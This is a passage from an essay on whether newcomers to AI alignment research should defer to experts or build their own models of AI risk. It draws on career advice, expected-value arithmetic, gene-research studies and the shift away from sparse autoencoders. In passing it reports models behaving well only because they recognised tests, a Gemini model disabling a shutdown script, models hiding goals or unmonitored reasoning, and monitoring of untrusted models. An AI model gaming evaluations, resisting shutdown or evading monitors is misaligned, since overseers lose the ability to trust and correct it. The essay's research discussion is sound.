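Deferring can also harm the person who defers. In *my mistakes on the path to impact*, another effective altruist writes that from about 2015 to 2019, the main message she took from the community was that she shouldn't trust her own judgment. Nobody told her exactly whom to defer to, or how. She did many things just because they seemed like what effective altruists do, and she wishes she had developed stronger beliefs of her own.

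### Learning on the job or thinking it through

Nanda suggests that people spend about 10% of their time in the long run, or half a day a week, on strategy and forming their own views, and more early on, when they have big career decisions to make. If Shah's months of reading and thinking came to three months of full-time work, they would take two and a half years at 10% of a person's time.

Ngo's career advice also puts practical work first. He tells people with little research experience that their main priority should be finding the best mentor they can, even outside alignment, since most of the best researchers and mentors don't work on it yet. He wants them to start working with real neural networks early. For most people who have already chosen alignment research but lack a machine learning background, he ranks practical skills above mastering the field's basic ideas, which they can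 learn as they go. He sees many junior people who want to do "conceptual research", and he tells them to assume it's useless until it leads to code or a proof.

His main exception is building threat models, which Shah says he learned by thinking. Ngo was also strong at this, and he found his place in the field by investigating the best argument that AGI would be misaligned.

Nanda replied to Shah that shutting himself in a room for months would exhaust him, and that his own advice might not suit everyone. Working in the field had shown him many research agendas and the flaws in each. Shah said that he had learned about those too, but from papers and blog posts. Practice and his supervisors' advice had mainly taught him how to do research. So the two mostly agree about research skill and differ only over the picture of the whole risk. Shah's method clearly worked for him, but nobody knows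 how many others tried it and gained nothing. Shah also calls it reasonable to choose an area by deferring to others and then build a model of only that area.

Ada had five years of hands-on experience and had read a good deal, but she still had no view. When she disagreed with her friends, they would send her a link, and if it didn't convince her, they'd often drop the subject. She thought she lacked conversations in which someone would set the experts aside, tell her plainly what they believed themselves, and listen to her own messy intuitions. Near the end of her post, she invited any reader willing to have that kind of conversation to write to her. Nanda's main method for building a model is similar. He asks researchers why their work reduces the risk, repeats the answer in his own words, and lets them correct him. Even Shah's months of reading included some conversation.

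## Does choosing a good problem require a model of the risk?

Newcomers who don't know what to work on often ask an expert. In his career FAQ, Shah describes how this can go wrong even when the expert is right. In his example, Bob wants to work on alignment and asks Alice, an expert he trusts, what would be most valuable. She says, "probably robustness of neural networks".

Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could cause harm and a rough idea of what might prevent it. One group of solutions looks especially good to her, and the nearest word for it is "robustness", which is all Bob hears. Suppose he builds an image classifier that still recognises a bus after someone alters a few pixels, while Alice had in mind AI agents that keep behaving well in situations unlike anything in their training. Bob's project could succeed completely and do nothing about the problem that worried her. Shah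 expects something like this to happen, because Alice's answer depended on many considerations that Bob doesn't know about.

Shah would rather Bob started by working out how solving robustness would reduce the risk, and began a project only once he had a satisfying answer. Bob might end up disagreeing with Alice. He might decide, say, that impact regularisation (training an AI to avoid large side effects) is more valuable. Alice has more experience, so if Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should probably bet on her. But he has to choose a project, and he is far more likely to do useful work on a topic he understands. Shah puts Bob's chance of valuable progress at perhaps 1% on robustness and 50% on impact regularisation. Bob should then follow Alice only if

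1% × value of progress on robustness > 50% × value of progress on impact regularisation

which means that progress on her topic has to be more than 50 times as valuable as progress on his. Shah thinks it probably isn't. The same rule works for any two topics. If you are ten times as likely to succeed on the second, choose the first only if it's more than ten times as valuable.

Shah made up both percentages to illustrate the point, and the argument depends on them. If an hour's conversation with Alice about what she meant would raise Bob's chance on robustness to 10%, her topic would only have to be five times as valuable as his. If Bob is also overconfident, and his real chance on his own topic is 5%, he should follow Alice even if her topic is only a little more than half as valuable. The 50% estimate for Bob's own topic looks generous for a newcomer, since Ngo warns in his career advice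 that most research fails.

A factor of 50 may not be outlandish either. Ngo thinks one plan for governing AI could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. If technical research topics vary that much, Alice's topic could be worth following even at Shah's original odds. Bob should also rely heavily on Alice's opinion when estimating how valuable the two topics are, since Shah agrees that she is more likely to be right about that.

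Bob's problem in this story is that he doesn't know what Alice meant. He could solve it by building a full model of AI risk, but a page of notes from Alice might be enough. Shah adds that if Alice could mentor him, working on her agenda would probably do more good than either of Bob's other options.

### When experts doubt the odds and the payoff

Bob and Alice disagree about which topic matters more. People who want to try something unpopular often face a bigger disagreement, because experts think the project probably won't work and wouldn't achieve much if it did. One commenter in an online discussion about deference among effective altruists showed how easy it is to mishandle such a disagreement.

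Suppose you think a new plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, and experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. You trust their judgment exactly as much as your own. The plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on theirs, so its value is the average of those, $455. Averaging the two chances (50%) and the two payoffs ($550) before multiplying would wrongly give $275.

The lower figure comes from treating the chance and the payoff as unrelated questions. That gives four equally likely possibilities: you are right about both ($900), the experts are right about both ($10), you are right only about the chance ($90), or you are right only about the payoff ($100). Their average is $275. But if both disagreements come from a single underlying one, such as how AI systems will behave once they are very capable, whoever is right about that is probably right about both, which removes the two mixed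 cases from the average.

This can change which project you choose. Suppose the alternative is a popular project that everyone agrees is worth $360. Someone who averages the chances and payoffs separately will choose the popular project, while someone who works out the expected value under each view and then averages the two will choose the unpopular one.

The commenter concluded that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions. The person who started the discussion disagreed, and gave the example of something sticking out of the ground that could be a treasure chest or a boulder. A chest is easier to dig up, and only a chest is worth digging up. To value the dig, you multiply the chance that it's a chest by the chance of getting it out if it is one, and by what the treasure is worth. Ordinary probabilities are enough for this calculation. That objection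 seems right, because the lower figure is an arithmetic mistake that you can avoid however much weight you give experts.

You have to give your own view at least 39% of the weight to prefer the unpopular plan to the $360 project. Someone who counted himself as one voice among eleven would value the plan at about $91. So a newcomer who accepts Lewis's case for modesty will seldom find that this correction changes his choice. It will matter more to people with good grounds to trust their own judgment.

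The example also leaves out the losses from failure. Another commenter imagined a pilot considering a way of landing that 99% of pilots think is unreasonable. If failure in the original example cost $1,000, the average of the two whole views would fall from a gain of $455 to a loss of $45. Most failed safety projects only waste time and money, but some could do harm, for example by making AI systems more capable without making them safer.

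### If the project went perfectly

Researchers can easily check their choice of problem by asking Shlegeris's question: if the project went as well as possible, how would it make powerful AI systems easier to align? Because the question assumes success, a researcher can't answer by talking about how hard the work is. Shlegeris thought the researcher who had no answer was doing less useful work as a result.

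Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, wasn't so sure. A lot of academic research, including much of mathematics, consists of playing with poorly understood ideas to see what is going on. He thought AI safety researchers could easily get absorbed in interesting problems that don't help. But he also thought the best way to achieve safety might involve many projects that don't look promising by Shlegeris's test, and perhaps many that turn out to be useless.

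Max Daniel took up the mathematical comparison. Ancient mathematicians wanted to know whether someone with only a ruler and compass could construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Proving that nobody can took about 2,000 years and modern number theory. Daniel suggested that if everyone working on the problem had needed a story about how their work would solve it, they might have kept drawing lines and circles and never developed the number theory. He also thought that doing only work with a clear path to a proof would be a very bad strategy for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

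Shlegeris offered Fermat's Last Theorem as a counterexample. Andrew Wiles saw that someone else's new result could plausibly lead to a proof, and spent seven years working towards one. Daniel agreed, but said that Wiles's plan wouldn't have worked 50 years earlier, because mathematicians hadn't developed the ideas he used. In Daniel's rough picture of the history, people attack a problem directly until they get stuck, spend a long time building up the surrounding theory, and then try again.

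Shlegeris was asking for less than his critics had thought. He only wants researchers to have a story they find persuasive themselves, even if no one else does. He often plays with ideas that excite him, and studies subjects on a hunch that they might be relevant. He also thinks it's much easier to pick an unusually important problem than an unusually effective way of solving it. By this standard, a researcher can be quite vague about method as long as she knows why a solution would matter.

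Daniel described three people who study how neural networks work internally. The first knows only that the topic was on some list, and Daniel and Shlegeris would both expect little from that person's work. The second understands the arguments about AI risk and has chosen to study networks in general because that knowledge would help in many possible futures. Daniel might be optimistic about that person's whole career, though he wouldn't expect a new research agenda from them within two years. The third can explain how the work fits into solving alignment. Daniel counts that as a good sign, but if that person were very junior, he might still recommend working through a textbook and all its exercises first.

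The mathematical examples support Kaufman less than they seem to, because most of the idle play that produced nothing has been forgotten. Mathematicians also know from long experience which areas tend to be worth studying, even when nobody can say what the benefit will be. Daniel thought the best defence of Shlegeris's view was that alignment researchers lack such experience, so they may have no good alternative to a story about how their work will help.

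Shlegeris's evidence is his impression that people who choose problems by asking what would be important to solve are noticeably more effective. He named Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, two well-known alignment researchers, as examples. But he himself judged whose work was good, and he may prefer work by people who think as he does. He said he'd love to see a high-quality investigation of historical examples.

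### Easy problems and important ones

In December 2024 Wentworth claimed that most of the alignment field was working on problems that are easy to make progress on and neglecting the ones that most need solving. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He attributed it to selection. A newcomer who picks a tractable problem soon has results, which bring jobs, funding and junior colleagues. A newcomer who picks a very hard problem may have nothing to show after two years, and leaves or switches to something easier. This can happen without anyone deciding that the easy problems matter most.

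If Wentworth is right, newcomers who pick the problems the field already works on are copying choices that were never based on importance, and they need a model of the risk to notice this.

One objection is that tractability should count. A problem that is 50 times as important is no better a choice if you are 50 times less likely to make progress on it. People also disagree about which problems are important. Ngo's list of research directions that newcomers overrate includes Wentworth's own work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would end up with many of the same concepts. In the interview with Wiblin, Shah said that researchers can already make step-by-step progress on overseeing systems smarter than people and on understanding what happens inside them. If so, some of the most important problems are also tractable.

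It would be hard to measure whether alignment researchers choose easy problems over important ones, because they don't agree on which problems are important. Geneticists can estimate a gene's importance by checking whether mutations that disable it do harm, and whether surveys of many people's genomes link it to disease. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues used such data in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018) to study why biologists write thousands of papers about some human genes and almost none about others.

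Fifteen basic properties of a gene, such as its length and how much of its product cells make, could predict its share of the literature fairly well. Biologists had long suspected that these properties made a gene easier or harder to study with older methods. Early discovery mattered too. The 16% of genes that biologists had written about by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Biologists did take importance into account, since the most studied genes were three to five times as likely to show signs of it, but the gap in attention was much larger, at 13-fold.

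Funding followed the same pattern. One model predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health from the genes' basic properties and when biologists first studied their equivalents in other species. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending, where 1 would be perfect. Adding more than 3,000 facts about which genes are involved in which diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and a model using only those facts reached 0.43.

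Stoeger and colleagues also found something close to Wentworth's selection effect. Junior scientists who published on the least studied fifth of genes were less likely to later lead their own research groups. *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* offers a likely reason: young faculty members typically have contracts and grants of five years or less, and it's hard to get a grant to study an unknown gene without preliminary data.

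But scientists may fear unpopular topics more than they need to. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) looked at 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Together, they found 18,295 genes whose activity changed, but their titles and abstracts named only 161 of those, mostly genes that biologists already knew well. Yet since 2001, papers about obscure genes have typically got more citations than papers about better-known ones. That may be partly because biologists publish on an obscure gene only when the result is striking.

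So researchers in at least one field do choose problems because they are easy, and it would be surprising if alignment researchers never did. It's less clear that a model of what matters would have helped the geneticists. People in the field knew where to look, yet Richardson and colleagues note that 44% of the genes a US government programme identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's drugs had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. Even grants meant for exploratory research went mostly to familiar genes. When other biologists challenged the implications of the 2018 study, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues answered in *Reply to “Far away from the lamppost”* (2018) that biology's successes didn't remove the need to look more widely. In the original study, they had asked for stable, long-term funding for people willing to study the unknown. A newcomer to alignment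 with an excellent model of the risk but only a one-year grant may also choose a problem because it is easy.

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) uses economic models of scientists who weigh the fame of solving a big new problem against what they lose by setting other projects aside. In these models, career incentives can spread researchers efficiently across problems, but there's no guarantee that they will. Even sharing partial results can backfire, if it discourages people who would have made an important contribution from starting on the problem.

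### Choosing with less than a full model

Ngo advises people to choose among kinds of AGI safety work mainly by personal fit, meaning what they are really good at and really enjoy. He thinks the difference between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of jobs in the field. This fits the rule from Bob's choice that if you are 20 times as likely to succeed in one job, the other is worth taking only if success in it would be more than 20 times as valuable. You can learn about your fit without a model of AI risk by trying concrete work and seeing how quickly you improve.

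Shlegeris largely agrees about fit. At one extreme, he says, problems vary wildly in importance, and everyone should work on the most important one, whatever their talents. At the other, nobody can tell which problems are more important, and people should do what they're best at. He thinks people should choose a cause mostly by importance, then choose work within that cause mostly by what they do best. But he also says that some directions within AI safety are much more promising than others, and that finding them takes reasoning backwards from the goal. These two opinions are in tension, but they are compatible if most directions are of similar value and a few are worth almost nothing. Bob might be very well suited to making image classifiers robust, but that work still wouldn't help with Alice's problem. To avoid that mistake, he needs to answer Shlegeris's question about his own project,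 which requires much less than a full model of how AI could cause catastrophe.

Bob could get an answer from a good list of problems. Ngo has published a list of about two dozen topics in AI governance, such as tracking AI chips around the world or detecting secret data centres. He wishes each topic had a world expert on how it applies to AGI, and he thinks someone with no background could pick one and advance what people know about it within six months. Nanda has published 200 open problems in interpretability. If each problem comes with a paragraph explaining why a solution would matter, a reader learns much of what Bob failed to learn from Alice.

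Lists go out of date, though. Shah recalls that two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of training AI systems on more writing about alignment to make them better at helping with alignment research. By December 2025 opinion had almost reversed, because such writing might teach a system to act like the malicious AIs it describes, or help a misaligned system get around the safeguards it discusses. Someone who took the original idea and the reason for it from an old list would have had a clear account of why the work mattered, but to see the problem they'd have needed to think about what else an AI might learn from the same documents.

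Another option, which Shah considers reasonable, is to defer to others when choosing an area and build a model of that area only. There is some evidence from roughly similar careers. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the papers of more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and junior scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*. Junior scientists whose topics were moderately far from their mentor's had the most citations over their careers, while those who stayed very close or moved very far away had fewer. Junior scientists who eventually outdid their mentors tended to start in one of the mentor's side interests and then add topics of their own.

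This isn't a reliable recipe, because the researchers counted citations, which measure attention better than usefulness, and they couldn't count people who struck out on their own early and then left science. In chemistry, 37% of the junior scientists had more impact than their mentor only in the mentor's side topics, and 1% only in the mentor's main topics. Some of that gap follows almost automatically from the definition of a main topic as one where the mentor published a lot. People can also move to a new topic because they have a model of why it matters, or just because there's a job in it. *Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021) found that among more than 14,000 physicists, those who changed direction more also tended to gain more in impact, but it too leaves out anyone whose change of direction ended their career.

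Some people in alignment now hardly have to choose a problem. Shah told Wiblin that his team at Google DeepMind has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do. The hard part is adding a safety measure to Gemini, the company's main AI model, without harming its performance on perhaps a hundred other things it has to do well. Compared with a year or two earlier, he had more need for people who want to do the obvious thing and finish it, and less need for people who want to find the ideal approach and write a paper about it. He still wants people with research taste, partly because someone has to design good tests of whether the safety measures work.

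When asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named work on AI control by Redwood Research, Shlegeris's organisation. Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its AI systems. Redwood added a way to work out how reliable the monitoring would be, which depends on separating models that developers can trust from more capable ones that might be working against them. Redwood's researchers could hardly have asked that question without a specific account of how an AI system might act against the people running it, but Shah's engineers can use the answer without having developed that account themselves.

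## Do independent models help researchers notice a failing agenda?

A research agenda that was a good choice when a researcher joined it can be a bad one two years later. Shlegeris thinks that people who don't really understand the argument for their work may miss the change, because they can hear a counterargument without realising that it should change their mind.

He first came to care about AI safety because he believed, roughly, that superintelligence would be a big deal and that nobody knew how to choose a good goal for one. He later saw that he had taken several things for granted, including that researchers could do useful technical work before they knew what kind of technology AGI would use. If he had read strong evidence that safety methods never carry over from one kind of AI to another, he could not have seen from the argument as he knew it that this was terrible news for his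 plans. He thinks there are good answers to the objections he had missed, and he was still convinced ten years later.

### An argument with its gaps marked

Shlegeris's "sorrys", the marks for unproved steps in an argument, are easiest to understand with a real agenda. When a language model reads text, it turns it into long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to split those numbers into features, each of which is active only occasionally and, with luck, stands for a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Many interpretability researchers worked on sparse autoencoders in 2024. One of them might have written down this argument for doing so:

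| Step | Status in early 2024 | A result that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A future AI system may have a harmful goal and hide it during tests. | Sorry | Very capable systems with bad goals keep showing them openly, so ordinary tests catch them. |
| 2. The system's internal activity contains information about the goal. | Some evidence, from simpler concepts | Researchers plant a goal in a network and can find no trace of it inside. |
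| 3. A sparse autoencoder can split that activity into the concepts the network uses. | Sorry | The features keep turning out to be odd fragments of concepts, or to leave important ones out. |
| 4. People can use the features to find the goal when simpler methods fail. | Sorry | Simpler methods do just as well. |
| 5. A developer who learns of the goal will fix the system or hold it back. | Sorry | Developers release systems despite such warnings. |

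Suppose someone invents an autoencoder that reproduces a network's activity more accurately. A person who knows only that sparse autoencoders are important will count this as progress, but a person with the table can see that it helps with step 3 at most, and only if the more accurate features are also closer to the network's own concepts. No improvement to autoencoders would fix step 5 if a company ignored a clear warning and released a dangerous system anyway.

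Most real arguments aren't a single chain of reasoning. Sparse autoencoders, for example, could fail to find hidden goals and still be useful for another reason. Shlegeris prefers to weigh many small arguments, and he often changes his mind about one of them while his larger beliefs change slowly.

### The test that sparse autoencoders lost

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda runs, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For months it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a network's activity from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how good a score had to be for the tool to be useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned that much in the first half of the year.

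The team then tried a practical task, which was to detect whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, described the work in March 2025. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into complying, and the jailbreaks in the test did not appear in the training data. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as one to put an alarming piece of text into capital letters.

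The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each number inside the network by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The other detectors used one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team had predicted that these would work better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

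The opposite happened. The probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, which means it would almost always rate a randomly chosen harmful request as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one. A single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new requests of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

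Another experiment suggested that this happened because the autoencoder discarded information the detector needed. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity instead of on the activity itself, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests and about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders did help in one way, because their features showed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. A detector could have told the examples apart just by looking for question marks. The team cleaned up the data, which probably improved the linear probe too.

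### How much one bad result should count

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing direction. They had also seen autoencoders do poorly at steering models and making them forget things. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had tested autoencoders where they were supposed to have an advantage, such as on scarce or badly labelled data. Autoencoders sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

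Weak results can add up. Suppose you think at first that sparse autoencoders are equally likely to be a game changer or only a modest tool. Suppose also that they'd fail a test like this 40% of the time if they were a game changer and 80% of the time if they were a modest tool. Each failure then halves the odds that they're a game changer. After four independent failures, those odds are 1:16, or about 6%.

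These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how well researchers choose their tests. If even a game changer would fail 75% of the time because the tasks don't suit it, the same four failures lower the chance only from 50% to 44%. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, raised a similar objection when discussing the results with Nanda. He thought even an autoencoder that split a network's activity perfectly might not produce better detectors than a linear probe. In the table's terms, he thought the experiment gave some evidence about step 4 and very little about step 3.

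Nanda answered that a complete and clean split should have done better, and that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders weren't finding the right concepts. He changed his own mind because the autoencoders had failed at several tasks, good uses had been hard to find, and the features had turned out to have flaws. For example, a feature for "starts with E" may learn to skip the word "elephant" because another feature already covers it.

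Marks also realised during the discussion that people had wanted sparse autoencoders for different reasons. Some had hoped to list everything going on inside a network, so that no dangerous goal could go undetected. He thought these people probably needed to change their minds a lot. He had never expected that much and had treated autoencoders as a rough way to group a network's activity, so he had less to revise. This is good evidence for the mechanism Shlegeris describes, because the same result should have changed two researchers' views by very different amounts, and neither could have worked out how much without knowing why they wanted the tool.

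### Was it the model or the feedback?

In December 2025 the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They said they had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, they would choose problems that matter for making AGI go well and check their progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

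Their main example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had behaved perfectly on the company's tests of misbehavior, apparently because it could tell they were tests. Researchers compared the network's activity on a pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about real use, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction might have caused some of the misbehavior, though the Google team doubted this. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

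Experimental feedback alone doesn't explain all of this. The team had plenty of feedback in early 2024, when it could train an autoencoder, score it and try to beat the score. But that feedback had no clear connection to anything the team wanted. Someone had to think of the useful question of what autoencoders would let people do that they couldn't do already.

That didn't take much of a model of AI risk. The team wanted a task with a clear score that other people cared about and that might suit autoencoders. Spotting a harmful request from a user is useful, but it has little to do with an AI system that hides its own goals. Kantamneni and Engels got similar results by comparing the method carefully with simple alternatives, as a good researcher in any part of machine learning might. Nanda had been able to explain a threat model since at least 2022, but he still spent months on a score he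 couldn't interpret.

A model of the risk mattered more after the results came in. Someone who only wanted to know how networks work would have had little reason to abandon autoencoders because a linear probe outperformed them. But the team was trying to reduce the risk from AGI, so it had to compare autoencoders with everything else it could be doing.

Someone with such a model may also have seen the problem sooner. In the December post's acknowledgements, the team thanks Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were". Shah built his picture of AI risk through months of reading and thinking, and he isn't mainly an interpretability researcher. But the acknowledgements don't specify which points he was right about, or when. Even if he did foresee the problem, the team didn't change direction until the experiments supported his view.

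Both men were in a position to act, since Nanda ran the team and Shah was a more senior colleague. Both put their names to the March post. A junior member could have run the comparison with a linear probe, which takes little compute, but could hardly have moved the whole team to other work. Nanda was also well known enough to influence people elsewhere. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he said he'd made the March post slightly provocative to help the field shift, and that some readers had wrongly concluded that he thought autoencoders were useless.

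### Giving up too early

A researcher can also see failure where there isn't any. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that some colleagues still hope to understand networks well enough that whatever remains unexplained won't matter. Others doubt that this will happen, but point out that the ambitious programme produced sparse autoencoders and may produce better tools. Nanda called this reasonable, though he doesn't agree. He was less patient with the reply that autoencoders will match probes in a year and outperform them a year later, because it's hard to say what result would count against it.

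Sparse autoencoders have done best when people don't know what they're looking for. In one experiment, Marks and others trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. Marks has since noted that an ordinary search through the training data also works well on this task, so the result is less impressive than it first looked. But that search requires access to the data, and it might not work on a goal that no one had planted.

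In a comment on the December post, Richard Ngo objected to the whole style of reasoning. He wrote that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it's nearly impossible to give a theory of change in advance for the most important ones. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

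Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps, and Nanda agreed. The team had conceded in its post that undirected work might produce the biggest insights and that some of the field should do it, but thought too many interpretability researchers already preferred such work.

Ngo's examples are better evidence against demanding a theory of change at the start than against checking whether a project is failing. Newton couldn't have predicted satellites, but he could tell whether he was learning something true by comparing his theory with the orbits of the planets. The Google team accepts tests of this kind. A researcher who claims to understand why a model deceives people can predict which small change to a prompt will make it stop, and then try it. The team usually aims to limit exploration to two weeks, which would have been hard for Darwin to meet, but it allows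 extensions and says that slower kinds of research need longer limits.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by Yogesh, makes a different criticism. Interpretability research can be judged by whether people learn how a model works, or by whether it improves some number, such as how often a model deceives its users. Yogesh fears that a team that tries to do both will end up caring only about the number. Because research on a network's internals takes a lot of resources, Yogesh expects it to keep losing to less demanding methods that ignore the internals, and people to drop it even when they are learning something.

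His example is a method that Anthropic published in May 2026, in which one language model describes another's internal activity in plain words. The descriptions are easy to read, but Anthropic warned that they can include things that aren't there. A monitor built this way might report that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't.

That is a serious problem, though it seems to call for better tests rather than fewer. Planting a known goal in a model and checking whether the description matches it does measure understanding. Yogesh's argument is stronger for research that isn't yet good enough to pass any test, because the team's method can't distinguish it from research that never will be.

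### What happened in 2026

In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and described a new version. But by December, Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction in much the same way as Google's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking networks down into understandable parts, and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

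This supports the Google team's judgment less than a separate decision would, because Jack Lindsey had commented on a draft of Google's December post, and the post's main example was his group's work on Sonnet 4.5. Two leading teams moving the same way might even be a new case of crowding. Still, Anthropic had its own reasons. Its models had done things nobody wanted, including attacks on real computer systems, and people needed to know why.

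Another of Lindsey's reasons is that models have become better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reported this of Claude Mythos 5.2, and noted that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. This counts against part of the earlier case made by Google's team, which had been impressed by how much it could learn just by reading a model's written reasoning. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and its reasoning showed that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once the researchers told it that shutdown did, it always complied.

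A researcher who took up the pragmatic approach because Nanda recommended it might not connect this news to their own work. If they knew the reasons for it, they would realise that an easier alternative to studying a network's internals was getting worse, and that comparisons from 2025 might need repeating.

### Giving up the programme and keeping the model

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, also gave up an ambitious programme. In a December 2020 strategy update, it said that research it had begun in 2017 had gone more slowly than its leaders hoped, and that it was looking for other plans. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

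Few people had more detailed models of AI risk than MIRI's leaders, and this probably helped them decide to stop pursuing their research agenda. They had a demanding idea of what a solution would have to do, so merely interesting results didn't satisfy them. Whether their models helped is hard to check because MIRI had kept most of the research private. Ngo, who disagrees with their pessimism, wrote in his comment that the older generation at least know what they have given up on. He worries that newer researchers will abandon the search for a deep understanding of intelligence without learning what that search involved.

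MIRI and Nanda's team each gave up a research programme without giving up their view of the danger. Nanda's team then moved to a series of smaller technical problems, while MIRI's leaders turned to persuading governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligent system. They chose differently because they disagree about whether partial measures can prevent a catastrophe. Nanda thinks such measures can greatly reduce the risk, so he still had useful technical work to do after the attempt at full understanding failed. MIRI's leaders thought that partial measures would fail against a superintelligent system.

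### Attachment to one's own model

People who have spent years building a model may be slow to see what is wrong with it. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students played executives who had to decide which division of a company should get research money. Students who learned that their own earlier choice had done badly gave that division more money than students who had inherited the same bad choice from someone else. The exercise was short and the money imaginary, so the result may not carry over to scientists, who have more to lose by continuing failing work but also have their reputations tied to it.

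The Google team believes that many researchers stick with unproductive ideas for too long. It offers no data for this, but it admits to a related bias of its own towards exciting and complicated techniques.

A detailed model can make a failing agenda harder to notice, because it gives a researcher more ways to explain away bad results. Smith and colleagues listed several possible reasons why autoencoders had performed worse than the linear probe. Perhaps harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might fail. Or perhaps their autoencoders had learned the right concepts badly or missed some, and better training would help. They wrote that it's extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from a fixable one. A researcher who favored autoencoders could have chosen the fixable explanation every time, and no single experiment would have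 proved him wrong.

It helped that the team had predicted beforehand that the autoencoder would do better on unfamiliar requests, because the team then couldn't easily claim that the test had never been relevant. The team did later become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won.

People who defer have no theory of their own to defend, so they can change direction as soon as the person they trust does. Someone who worked on autoencoders only because Nanda thought them promising could have stopped in March 2025, perhaps sooner than a colleague who had such a theory. But if Nanda had been too attached to autoencoders to stop, the people deferring to him would have carried on as well.

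The team's own safeguard is to decide in advance how long to explore an idea, then discuss it with someone outside the project. If there's still no task to test the idea on, the team allows one more fixed period but advises against a third.

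## Do independent models lead to original ideas?

Advocates also claim that people who work things out for themselves have ideas that people who defer would miss. A commenter on Nanda's second post suggested this might happen because each person in a field knows only part of what the field knows, and someone who knows an unusual part will find some ideas obvious that seem weird or wrong to everyone else. So a government adviser should probably start by learning what the leading alignment researchers believe and why, but a researcher who wants new ideas probably shouldn't start there.

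The commenter quoted Richard Hamming, a longtime Bell Labs mathematician. In his lecture *You and Your Research* (1986), Hamming warned that people who constantly read what others have done will think the way those others did. He advised them to get the problem reasonably clear, then "refuse to look at any answers" until they had worked out how they would solve it. But he also told them to keep up with their field, mainly to find out what the problems are.

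Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given similar advice. According to *Notes from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he tells creative researchers to read a bit of the literature and look for something that everybody seems to be doing wrong. He thinks they should trust their intuitions, because people with good intuitions will eventually succeed and it doesn't matter what people with bad ones do. That last part is doubtful, since someone with bad intuitions can still do useful work on a project somebody else designed. Hamming and Hinton are also famous because their own ideas worked, and people rarely seek advice from researchers who ignored the literature and got nowhere.

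A 2022 list of traps for new alignment researchers applies the same idea to AI safety. One trap is thinking you must catch up on the literature before having ideas of your own. The list recommends writing down naive hypotheses early, because some ideas come more easily before you've absorbed other people's ways of dividing up the problem. For example, newcomers soon hear that alignment has an "outer" part (choosing the right goal to train for) and an "inner" part (making sure the trained system has that goal). Many then try to solve one or the other without asking whether this is a good way to divide the problem.

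### What makes a combination unusual

The commenter's account doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to read less. Suppose everyone in a field knows the same 200 facts, and an idea comes from putting two facts together. Everyone can then find the same 19,900 pairs. A newcomer who also knows ten facts from another field can make 2,000 pairs that mix the two fields if she has learned all 200 facts, but only 500 if she has learned 50.

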